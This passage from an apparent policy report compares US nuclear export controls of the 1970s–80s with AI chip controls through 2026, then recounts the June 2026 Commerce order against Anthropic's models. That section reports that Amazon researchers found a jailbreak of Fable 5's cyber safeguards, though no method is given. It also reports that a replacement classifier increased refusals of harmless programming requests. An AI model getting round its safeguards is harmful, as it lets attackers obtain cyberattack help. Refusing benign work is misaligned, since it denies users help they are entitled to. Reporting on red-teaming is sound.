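|---|---|
| Contracts already signed | 273,000 |
| Requests still pending | 91,000 |
| Total demand | 364,000 |
| What the plants could supply | 290,000 |
| What they could supply with changes to their operation | 320,000 |

The AEC suspended new contracts in mid-1974 and then allocated the capacity it had. All 15 pending American requests got standard contracts, but only 33 of the 78 foreign ones did. The other 45 customers got contracts conditional on regulators approving recycled plutonium as reactor fuel. President Nixon promised that the United States would supply them regardless. The AEC then announced that it would take no more long-term orders and that private companies should build the next plants. By early 1975 no company had firmly committed to building one.

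GAO warned that the halt might encourage foreign suppliers and reduce some of the United States' influence over other countries' nuclear policies. But foreign competition had started before the halt. European utilities had shown little interest in American contracts that spring, partly because two European consortia, Eurodif and Urenco, were planning their own plants. The Soviet Union was already offering slightly lower prices and more flexible terms.

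It is easier to establish when the US share of the enrichment market later fell than by how much. American plants still served most foreign reactors in November 1977, according to GAO's *Uranium Enrichment Policies and Operations* (1977), though one scenario for future demand assumed they would supply only 35 per cent of the foreign market. By January 1984 the Department of Energy was offering a new kind of contract, with a ten-year ceiling on prices, to slow the fall in its share. GAO's *The U.S. Uranium Enrichment Services Program* (1985) attributed the decline to high prices, foreign competition and weaker prospects for nuclear power. Customers could also buy enriched uranium on a growing secondary market.

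Better figures exist for American exports of reactors and equipment. A 1977 GAO report cited industry estimates that the American share of nuclear export orders fell from 85 per cent through 1972 to 42 per cent in the next three years. The 1978 Act cannot have caused that fall, which came before it. GAO's *U.S. Nuclear Non-Proliferation Policy* (1980), published the day before the Senate voted on Tarapur, found little evidence that the Act had led to lost sales, although it could not determine the overall effect. Foreign customers complained about licence delays. Earlier restrictions, including limits on exporting enrichment technology, had contributed to the loss of reactor orders from Brazil and Iran between 1975 and 1977.

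Limited capacity and high prices probably drove away more of the United States' enrichment customers than export controls did. A supplier that stops taking orders loses customers whatever its export policy, and high prices drove away more in the 1980s. But the causes are hard to separate completely, because a foreign government that saw the AEC ration contracts in 1974 and Congress rewrite the terms of supply in 1978 had two reasons to want another source. In November 1980, GAO's *Evaluation of Selected Features of U.S. Nuclear Non-Proliferation Law and Policy* called reliance on American enrichment as a non-proliferation tool "an outdated idea".

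### Chip controls from 2022 to early 2026

BIS issued the first broad controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022, to slow China's military modernisation. Whether a chip needed a licence depended partly on how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia soon designed versions of its chips with slower links, the A800 and H800, which it could sell to China without a licence.

On 17 October 2023 BIS replaced that test with one based on performance density, or computing power relative to chip size. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains that BIS also required licences for exports to 43 countries to stop Chinese buyers from going through intermediaries. Nuclear regulators have had less trouble with products redesigned to avoid controls, because a fuel company cannot make uranium that falls just under the enrichment limit and still works in a bomb.

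The AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's last chip rule, came closest to nuclear practice. Published in January 2025, it required licences for exports of advanced chips to almost everywhere and divided the world into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy nearly freely, while China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes remained cut off.

Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes the caps that the countries in between faced. Each could receive the equivalent of 50,000 H100s between 2025 and 2027, or twice that if its government signed an agreement with the United States. A company there could also buy about 1,700 a year without a licence. Large American cloud companies could exceed the caps if they met security standards and kept most of their AI chips in the United States.

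The government agreements resembled the section 123 agreements for cooperation that nuclear exports need, because a country could get more by promising more. But the rule placed Israel, Poland and Switzerland in the middle group, and several governments objected. Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but BIS announced shortly before that date that it would not enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. BIS did not formally withdraw the rule until November 2026.

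Meanwhile the government loosened controls on China itself. After President Trump decided in December 2025 to allow H200 sales, BIS considered applications case by case. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, later released records of the approvals. Radar Online's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026) reports that BIS approved the sale of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026.

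That is over 120 times as many as the 7,000 chips that Hsu agreed to buy for the smuggling ring. If every approved chip were as fast as an H100, they would fill 27 clusters, each large enough to train a 10^26 FLOP model in 90 days. But approval does not mean the chips were delivered, and Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

### Renting instead of buying

Chinese companies can also use advanced chips without importing them. Data centres in Southeast Asia have rented computing capacity to Chinese customers since the first controls in 2022. According to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that such remote access could make up a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026.

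BIS responded on 16 November 2026 with a rule that took effect three days later. One part requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. No licence is needed if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that in these cases the supplier must send BIS a monthly report listing the parties, destination, product, quantity and date. BIS will therefore learn about an American company's new chips in Malaysia, though the company does not have to report its chips in Texas.

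The other part covers remote access. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a foreign data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under arms embargoes. BIS states the limit in "total processing performance" (TPP), which multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number it handles. For an H100 working with 16-bit numbers:

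989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure of 750 chips. This limit is very low compared with Biden's unfinished domestic rule, which would have required owners to report clusters of about 101,000 H100s, more than 130 times as many.

The rule also applies after the chips are delivered. A data centre that starts serving Chinese customers above the limit needs a licence for the change of use, even if it bought its chips lawfully for something else. Centres that already do so have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to get one. BIS exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops. The limit on Chinese customers still applies to data centres that American companies run abroad, so the exemption for American buyers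 in the five countries covers only the delivery of chips.

BIS may not have the legal power to do all this. It used to advise that renting out computing power was a service outside the export rules, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it authority over such services. Congress has not passed it. BIS now maintains that its 2023 ban on exporting chips "for an entity" in China already covered chips whose computing power a Chinese company rents. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) openly mocks that claim, since this reading does not appear in the 2023 text.

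The remote-access part applies only to data centres abroad. It does not cover a Chinese developer that rents the same chips in Texas, though other restrictions may apply, such as the ban on supporting Chinese military intelligence.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, became the best-known case of this kind. It provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, and US authorities suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). The authorities began investigating in 2024. In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for its sales records, and the next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026).

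American and Singaporean officials also visited a Megaspeed site in June 2025 and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive, according to AiSeek's *US blacklists Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies* (2026). But BIS did not act against the company until 23 November 2026. By then, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had briefly resigned after scrutiny of his ties to Alice Huang.

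BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, a register of foreign parties that need a licence for anything covered by US export rules, and will refuse their applications by default. The notice cites a "significant risk" of diversion, though Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that it does not say any diversion took place. Megaspeed says that it obeys the export rules. Fakti's *Nvidia scandal widens* reports that Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, called the listing of its Singapore subsidiary a mistake.

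Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls at the National Security Council, thinks the listing does almost nothing. Most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule extends American controls to foreign-made goods that depend on American technology, but BIS did not apply the Entity List version of it to Megaspeed. HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026) reports his objection but adds that chips may fall under US rules for other reasons. BIS has a separate, worldwide version of the rule for advanced AI chips, and the November rule already requires a licence to send such chips to Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand. The gap is therefore probably smaller than McGuire suggests.

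### The defence bill

By early December 2026, Congress was close to tightening the controls. According to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, House and Senate leaders and the relevant committee chairmen had agreed to include three measures in the final text of the annual defence bill. Neither the text nor the vote on it was final, though Congress has passed this bill every year for half a century.

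The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, one step above the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also limit remote access from overseas data centres. The Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment and press allied governments to do the same.

The third measure, the Chip Security Act, would make the Commerce Department require some way of tracking the location or inventory of exported chips. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three measures, said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". Like the monthly reports, the requirement would start when chips leave the country. Nvidia has already said it will require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its own tracking software.

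An earlier proposal, the GAIN AI Act, would have given American companies first claim on AI chips before sellers could ship them to China. Nvidia and the White House helped to remove it from the 2025 defence bill. The AEC also put domestic buyers first in 1974, when it gave every American utility a standard contract and left most foreign customers waiting. But those foreign customers were mostly in allied countries, and the United States wanted to keep their business, whereas supporters of the GAIN AI Act were willing to lose Chinese buyers.

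### The same 10,000 chips in three places

Suppose a supplier has 10,000 H200s to sell in December 2026. An H200 does arithmetic at about the same speed as an H100, so the 10,000 chips together have roughly 158 million TPP, 13 times the remote-access limit.

| Destination | Buyer | Licence from BIS to deliver? |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | Any buyer that will keep the chips in the country | No |
| Malaysia | American company | No, if the supplier files monthly reports |
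| Malaysia | Malaysian company | Yes, decided case by case |
| Malaysia | Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate | Yes, with a presumption of refusal |
| Shenzhen | Chinese company | Yes, decided case by case |

The Texas buyer can install the chips, move them to Ohio or resell them to another American company without telling BIS, the gap Hao Global used.

For the Malaysian company, BIS would consider national security, the quality of Malaysia's export controls and how well its government cooperates on enforcement. After delivery, the company could rent about 760 of the chips to Chinese customers, but it would need another authorisation to rent them more. If the data centre cannot identify its customers' owners, the supplier has to treat that as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. The Malaysian government plans to make data centres disclose their AI chip imports and electricity use, which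 may give it a better record of the chips in Malaysia than the United States has of the chips on its own territory.

The sale to Shenzhen has the clearest legal answer, but its outcome is the hardest to predict. BIS could approve it, as it approved hundreds of thousands of other chips in early 2026, and could later reverse that decision by changing its policy, without a new law. Nvidia, however, has stopped making such sales. If the chips were Blackwells, the AI Overwatch Act would turn Trump's current refusal to allow them into a statutory ban lasting at least 18 months.

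### Decisions, promises, inspections and objections

The NRC, an independent commission, can refuse a nuclear export even when the President wants it. Under the U.S. Code, it must then publish its reasons and any separate opinions, so anyone can still read why Ahearne changed his vote. If an application meets every legal requirement, the NRC must grant it. BIS, by contrast, belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American trade. It consults other departments, and it announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the writing of the November rule. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue it. No independent body can refuse a chip licence and publish its reasons. BIS normally keeps individual licences confidential, so the public learned how many chips it had approved for China only because Mast released the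 records.

For nuclear exports, the recipient's government makes the main promises, on explosives, safeguards and reprocessing, while for chips the foreign buyer usually promises who will use them and where. The unenforced 2025 rule would also have rewarded governments for making promises, but under its replacement BIS only weighs a country's record. A reactor needs new fuel every year or two, which gives the supplier regular chances to object, whereas chips run for years without another delivery, although their owner will soon want faster ones.

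IAEA inspectors could check the American fuel at Tarapur, but they had no access to several other Indian facilities. Congress created the 1980 condition to close that gap. Chip inspectors face a harder version of the same problem because chips can be used remotely. American officials carry out some checks, like the one at Megaspeed, but no international agency does so routinely.

The Chip Security Act might not change this much. The version a House committee passed in March 2026 listed "periodic" site audits as one of several methods the Commerce Department could choose. Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal background, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move chips before they arrive. Nuclear inspectors make short-notice visits for this reason.

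Congress came within a few votes of stopping the Tarapur shipment with a resolution that Carter could not have vetoed. Carter doubted that such resolutions were constitutional, and in 1983 the Supreme Court agreed with that general view in *INS v. Chadha*, holding that Congress cannot overrule the executive without sending the measure to the President. The sixty-day procedure remains in the statute, but Congress would now probably need to pass a new law, over a veto if necessary, to block such an export. Chip exports have had no comparable waiting period. Under the current rules, members who dislike a particular licence can only hold hearings, publish the records or try to change the law. The AI Overwatch Act is meant to give Congress more oversight of exports.

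## Whether restraint at home strengthened nuclear export policy

A government that asks others to give up a technology may be more convincing if it gives up the technology too. The United States tried this in the 1970s, when Presidents Ford and Carter held back commercial reprocessing of nuclear fuel at home and asked other countries not to build or sell reprocessing plants. The American example may have helped persuade other industrial countries. But most of the governments that gave in depended on the United States for fuel, money or protection, and South Korea gave in before Ford had held back reprocessing at home.

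### Plutonium from used fuel

Reprocessing separates the plutonium and leftover uranium in used reactor fuel from the waste. Workers cut up the fuel rods, dissolve the contents in nitric acid and draw off the uranium and plutonium with solvents. In the 1970s many engineers expected to make the world's uranium last much longer by burning the plutonium in breeder reactors, which produce more plutonium than they consume.

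Used fuel is about 1 per cent plutonium and so radioactive that a thief would struggle to move it. Separated plutonium is far easier to handle. Japan later planned a plant at Rokkasho that would separate up to 8 tons of plutonium a year, according to the National Security Archive's *Japan Announces Policy Change on Plutonium Overhang* (2018), a collection of declassified documents with commentary. That amount is about 1,000 of the IAEA's significant quantities, so even a small measurement error could hide enough for several bombs. American officials also worried that a country might build up a stock under inspection and then renounce its promises, which no accounting system could prevent. India had used plutonium from its own reprocessing plant for its 1974 test.

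### What Ford and Carter gave up

In *Statement on Nuclear Policy*, Ford (1976) announced on 28 October that the United States would delay commercial reprocessing until it had resolved the uncertainties involved. He justified the delay on diplomatic grounds, saying that domestic programmes had to be "compatible with our international position on reprocessing". He also asked all nations to stop exporting reprocessing and enrichment technology for at least three years.

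Ford needed their agreement because the United States no longer dominated reactor exports. A White House memo from nine days earlier, the Ford Library's *Latest Version of a Presidential Nuclear Statement*, lists the draft's themes. One is that suppliers need to cooperate, since "our market position does not permit us to dictate solutions".

Ford offered binding letters of intent to supply fuel to countries that accepted limits on reprocessing and enrichment. But customers had booked all of America's enrichment capacity in 1974, so the United States could not take new orders, and Ford still needed authority from Congress to expand capacity.

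On 7 April, Carter (1977) went further than Ford in *Nuclear Power Policy Statement on Decisions Reached Following a Review*. He deferred commercial reprocessing indefinitely and also put off the commercial use of breeder reactors, which Ford had left alone. He refused federal encouragement or funding for the reprocessing plant that Allied-General Nuclear Services, a private company, was building at Barnwell, South Carolina. In December the NRC, at Carter's request, ended its proceedings on licensing plutonium recycling, and the Barnwell plant never operated commercially. Carter kept the embargo on exporting reprocessing and enrichment technology and proposed an international study of other fuel cycles.

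State Department officials had advised that the domestic programme, "more than any other element", would signal American intentions to other countries. Diplomats then used it as such a signal. A British government file from 1977, summarised in NonPro Archive's *Pages 7-8 from FCO 66928* (2023), records the United States presenting its domestic decisions alongside a request for consultations.

Foreign governments had some reason to doubt that the Americans were giving up much. Ford's advisers had told him that reprocessing was "useful but not crucial" for at least the next 10 to 20 years, according to a memo published by the Office of the Historian. Frontline's *Presidential Actions*, a history critical of Carter's policy, argues that Barnwell faced a long delay anyway. Environmental hearings could have taken two years, and the government had not yet designed its part of the plant, which would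 prepare the waste for disposal.

Carter also had electoral reasons to oppose reprocessing. According to *The Carter Administration and the Evolution of American Nuclear Nonproliferation Policy, 1977–1981* (2002), he came out against it early in his campaign to gain credibility with environmentalists, while assuring the nuclear industry that he did not oppose nuclear power.

### The sales to South Korea and Pakistan

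The United States began pressing other countries to limit nuclear exports before it adopted restraint at home. According to PBS, it objected to French and German deals that would have included reprocessing or enrichment plants for Pakistan, South Korea, Taiwan and Brazil. In April 1975 it brought the main suppliers together in London to agree on common export rules.

The United States could evidently stop a reprocessing plant abroad while a private company was building one in South Carolina. South Korea, which relied on American troops for its defence and American loans for its reactors, gave up its planned French reprocessing plant in January 1976, when American policy still assumed that reprocessing would go ahead in the United States. When President Ford later announced a delay in American reprocessing, he welcomed in the same statement the decisions South Korea and Taiwan had already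 made to forgo it.

The suppliers' behaviour gives more support to the idea that the American example mattered. France pledged in December 1976 to sell no more reprocessing plants, less than two months after Ford's statement, and West Germany followed in June 1977, two months after Carter's. But the London talks had begun in 1975, and neither country gave up reprocessing at home. Resources' *Limiting Nuclear Proliferation* notes that the pledges applied only to further exports and left existing agreements in place.

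France abandoned its sale to Pakistan in 1978, after Pakistan refused a design change that would have kept the plant from producing pure plutonium. By then Pakistan was also working on centrifuges to enrich uranium, and it used enriched uranium to build its bomb.

### The dispute over Tokai-mura

Japan was harder to influence. It was completing a reprocessing plant at Tokai-mura that would use fuel from the United States, and an earlier agreement gave the Americans a say over what Japan did with that fuel. But the Americans had previously encouraged Japan to reprocess, and Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda regarded the country's nuclear energy goals as a matter of "life and death".

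According to the National Security Archive, American officials considered three ways to let the plant operate:

- Japan could run it as a testing ground for international safeguards.
- Japan could reprocess a limited amount of fuel while experimenting with "co-processing", which leaves the plutonium mixed with uranium, so that the product can fuel a reactor but not a weapon.
- Japan could first convert the plant so that it did only experimental co-processing.

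Carter had suggested the conversion, but he settled for the limited operation that the State Department recommended. The September 1977 agreement let Japan run the plant for two years. Under it, Japan postponed a facility for turning the plutonium into a solid, although it had already paid a German company $5 million of the $15 million price. Japan also put off any major move towards a much larger reprocessing plant.

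The United States got this delay mainly through its rights over the fuel. Barnwell's suspension made the request less hypocritical, but Japan still wanted to join the countries that could be trusted with plutonium. Ryukichi Imai, a senior Japanese nuclear official, conceded in the talks that plutonium was not yet an economic fuel, but he wanted research on it to continue, only in the United States, the Soviet Union, the European Community and Japan.

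Resources reports that energy-poor nations thought only the United States, with its uranium and fossil fuels, could afford to put proliferation ahead of energy supply. Carter had contrasted America's coal with other countries' dependence on foreign oil. A country with few fuels of its own could believe he was sincere and still see no reason to copy his policy.

### Europe and the fuel cycle evaluation

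France and Britain did not accept that deferring reprocessing would help contain proliferation, according to *Plutonium, proliferation, and the price of reprocessing*, an article in *Foreign Affairs*. They also had a reprocessing business to protect. Japan's contracts to have its fuel reprocessed in Europe required it to pay 27 per cent of the construction cost of new plants there.

Carter took the argument to the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, a series of expert meetings that ran from October 1977 to February 1980. He hoped the experts would find ways to run reactors without separating plutonium. They found no technical way to remove the risk from reprocessing, and they did not rank fuel cycles by how much each would help a country get a bomb. They also failed to agree that recycling plutonium in ordinary reactors was a waste of money. The evaluation did lead Japan to hold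 back its larger plant while the meetings continued.

Carter was largely right about the economics. A Japanese research institute concluded during his presidency that Japan did not need the second plant. Japan's Monju breeder reactor ran for only 250 days in more than 20 years. By 2017 Japan owned 48 tons of separated plutonium, about 6,000 significant quantities, with no clear plan for using it. Carter could not persuade Japan, an ally, even with a good economic argument and a suspended plant in South Carolina, so domestic restraint was at best a weak way to persuade other countries.

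Officials in Carter's administration disagreed about what to try next. In 1980 Gerard Smith, his ambassador for non-proliferation, proposed giving Japan and Western Europe multi-year approval to reprocess spent fuel. He thought obstructing Japan would cause "major damage" to the alliance for little benefit. Robert Gallucci of the State Department replied that abandoning the 1977 policy might "only decrease our credibility".

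Gerald Oplinger, on the National Security Council staff, thought the United States had more leverage than Smith believed. It controlled over half of the used fuel that the new French and British plants could reprocess, and nearly all of the fuel for the Japanese one. It could have made the plants much riskier investments by applying its consent rights strictly. Setting an example failed, but Carter never tried this firmer pressure, so it is unknown whether it would have succeeded.

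Smith also rejected the idea that the United States had to treat all countries equally. It was already trying to prevent reprocessing in Argentina and Brazil while tolerating it in Japan, and he thought it absurd to treat Iraq and Libya like Japan and Germany.

### Reagan lifts the ban

President Reagan argued instead, in a statement of 16 July published by the Reagan Library (1981), that if the United States was not a reliable nuclear partner, other countries would "go their own ways" and American influence would diminish. He said he would no longer hinder reprocessing in countries with advanced nuclear programmes where he saw no proliferation risk. But he would continue to restrict transfers of sensitive technology and seek other suppliers' agreement to require IAEA safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities before any significant new deal.

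In October Reagan lifted the "indefinite ban" on commercial reprocessing at home (The American Presidency Project). He wanted private companies to take the lead, but none revived the business. SRS Watch (2024), a campaign group, writes that a prohibition "has held" since Carter, but the lack of commercial interest better explains why reprocessing has not resumed.

Reagan evidently saw no contradiction in permitting reprocessing at home while restricting exports of the technology. His presidency is an imperfect test of whether this policy would have damaged American credibility, because no American reprocessing plant opened that other governments could have objected to. His administration did give Japan long-term consent to reprocess American-supplied fuel, in an agreement that Congress approved in 1988. South Korea did not get the same consent and has continued to ask why it cannot do what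 Japan does.

President Clinton later did the reverse, holding back at home without asking other countries to follow. Frontline reports that he said in 1993 that the United States would not reprocess but would not interfere with other countries' programmes.

### International inspectors in American plants

The United States also made a smaller reciprocal gesture. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspection of their nuclear material, but the recognised nuclear powers do not have to accept inspections. During the negotiations, West Germany and Japan complained that inspections would burden only their industries and might expose commercial secrets to American competitors.

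In December 1967, President Johnson offered to open American nuclear facilities to IAEA inspection, except those with direct national security significance. President Ford reported in 1976 that negotiations were complete and the IAEA had approved the agreement, which took effect in 1980. The purpose of the inspections was to share the burden of inspection with other countries. They could not stop the United States from making bombs, since it already had thousands and kept its weapons plants out of the arrangement.

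West Germany and Japan both joined the treaty, but they also bargained separately over how the IAEA would inspect them, so it is hard to say how much the offer contributed. The offer was still better targeted than the deferral of reprocessing, because it addressed a specific complaint about unfair competition and put little burden on American companies. With the deferral, the United States was asking energy-poor countries to make the same sacrifice it had made, which was harder for them.

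### Denial and agreement for AI chips

Ford and Carter needed other governments to decide against building or selling plants. American chip controls do not require a comparable decision from China. BIS restricts what Chinese companies can buy or rent, whatever rules China imposes on its own developers, and the United States does not offer to limit its own training runs in return. If the controls keep chips out of China, they do so whether or not American data centres report to anyone. Supporters of the present controls therefore have little reason to accept domestic compute oversight for the sake of credibility, though smuggling may still be a reason to accept it.

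Chip export controls need cooperation from allies that make chips and chipmaking equipment. The closest nuclear counterpart is the London group of nuclear suppliers, whose members agreed on common export rules while several continued to reprocess spent fuel at home. Its record suggests that suppliers can coordinate exports without adopting the same restraint at home.

The argument matters much more if the United States wants other countries to limit dangerous AI development themselves. O'Keefe proposes an agreement to do this, in which sharing the benefits of AI would compensate members for the cost of regulation, much as Ford offered fuel to countries that gave up reprocessing. O'Keefe warns that some developing countries think the IAEA's benefit programmes delivered less than promised. He also suggests formal procedures to restrain the "unilateral impulses" of the most powerful members,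 and leaves open whether states such as China could join.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that a country be allowed to import advanced chips only if an international agency has certified its regulation of frontier AI. Developers would at first notify their governments of large training runs, and might later have to submit risk assessments or get approval in advance. International auditors could eventually visit data centres, including those in the United States if it took part.

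Belfield relies less on the United States setting an example than on other governments wanting the chips and wanting assurance that rivals were not undercutting them with laxer rules. That is closer to what worked in the nuclear case, where dependence on American supplies influenced governments more than American restraint at Barnwell did. But Belfield wrote while Biden's reporting requirements were in force and treated them as a first step. Trump has since revoked them, so the United States would be asking other countries to adopt rules that it does not have at the federal level. Belfield also accepts that the case for the scheme would weaken if better algorithms let developers do without huge clusters.

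The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?*, warns against drawing simple lessons from the nuclear system. In her account, governments adopted the controls they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones. At Tokai-mura, Carter wanted a plant that could not produce pure plutonium, but he accepted one that could, for two years and with a limited supply of fuel.

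## The 2026 use of export law to restrict AI models inside the United States

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used an export order to take two AI models off the American market for more than two weeks, although no federal statute lets it approve or withdraw a model domestically. The order formally applied only to foreigners, but export law also covers foreigners inside the United States. The developer, Anthropic, could not tell which of its users were foreigners, so Americans lost access too.

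### From release to recall in four days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 went to the public with heavy safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for help with possible cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that the government had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

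On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with compute, told officials that its researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). At least five other companies called the administration that night or the next morning. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the jailbreak, but according to Fortune (2026) he also said he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every leading developer's models.

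Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Axios's source at the company says the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any "foreign person" anywhere in the world. It threatened civil and criminal penalties and described how to apply, but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

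Lutnick partly relented on 26 June. His second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for recipients on an approved list. The exemption also covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that over 100 American companies and federal agencies were on the list. Fable 5 stayed restricted, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

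He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. 9to5Mac reports that Anthropic had agreed in exchange to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols for future releases, and report malicious activity.

### The dispute over the reason

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the fullest public account of the government's reasons. In a post reported in Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), he said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated the jailbreak, that the administration had asked Anthropic's Dario Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP's *The global implications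 of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day. The company said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor software vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could also find. Anthropic thought that no developer could yet make a model immune to every jailbreak, so applying this standard for recalls to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

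After two more weeks of testing, Anthropic reported that several less capable models, including some from competitors, could find the same vulnerabilities. It still trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also led to more refusals of harmless programming requests. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents.

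The public technical evidence therefore favours Anthropic, but the company supplied most of it. Anthropic says that government testers agreed its safeguards were extremely strong, but the government has not published an assessment. S&P Global reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, was asked about the letter at a House hearing and would neither confirm nor deny a press report about Jassy's part in it.

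Concern about Chinese access may also have motivated the restrictions. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a suspicion that someone in China had gained access to Mythos, though it could not establish who or how. An export control addresses that concern much better than it addresses a jailbreak, which is as useful to a criminal in the United States as to one abroad.

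Some observers suspected that the administration was acting on a grudge against Anthropic. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. A federal judge later ruled against the Pentagon in the supply-chain dispute, as Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports, but her ruling did not concern the export order. An administration official told Axios that the order singled out Anthropic because no other company's model exceeded the bar Mythos had set. The official said any future model at that level would have to go through the administration first.

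### How a deemed export works

Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. A foreign person is broadly anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. If a California company shows a controlled chip design to an Indian engineer on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to India, even if the engineer never leaves California.

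The rule covers technology and source code, not equipment, so the same engineer can run programs on a data centre's H100s without anyone making a deemed export. The rule therefore gives BIS some control over who learns how to make advanced chips in the United States, but not over who uses them.

The government applied the rule to Fable 5, which brought ordinary users in the United States under an export order. Giving a French student in Boston access to the model, for example, now counted as an export. Anthropic already blocked users in hostile countries by location, but it had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time. The order took effect immediately and carried criminal penalties, so the company switched the models off for everyone.

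A passport check would have solved only part of the problem, because many businesses had built the models into their own software. In an analysis published on Mondaq, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that these businesses might have to identify foreign employees who could reach a restricted model indirectly. An automated system that passed a foreign employee's question to Fable 5 could cause a deemed export even if the employee didn't know which model had answered.

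Lutnick's second letter avoided this difficulty by approving organisations along with their foreign staff, much as the NRC licenses a fuel plant rather than each worker in it. But this gave the government even more influence inside the United States. The June order never required a licence for an American company whose users were all American, yet in practice such a company also had to wait to appear on a Commerce Department list.

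### Is using a model an export?

BIS made the order through an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that normally precede a new rule. BIS fairly regularly uses such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* explains, but it had never used one to cover every foreigner in the world.

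The letter cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that Mythos's reported abilities gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but they know of no precedent for using the second ground against users in every country.

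The legal argument turns mainly on what Anthropic had supposedly exported.

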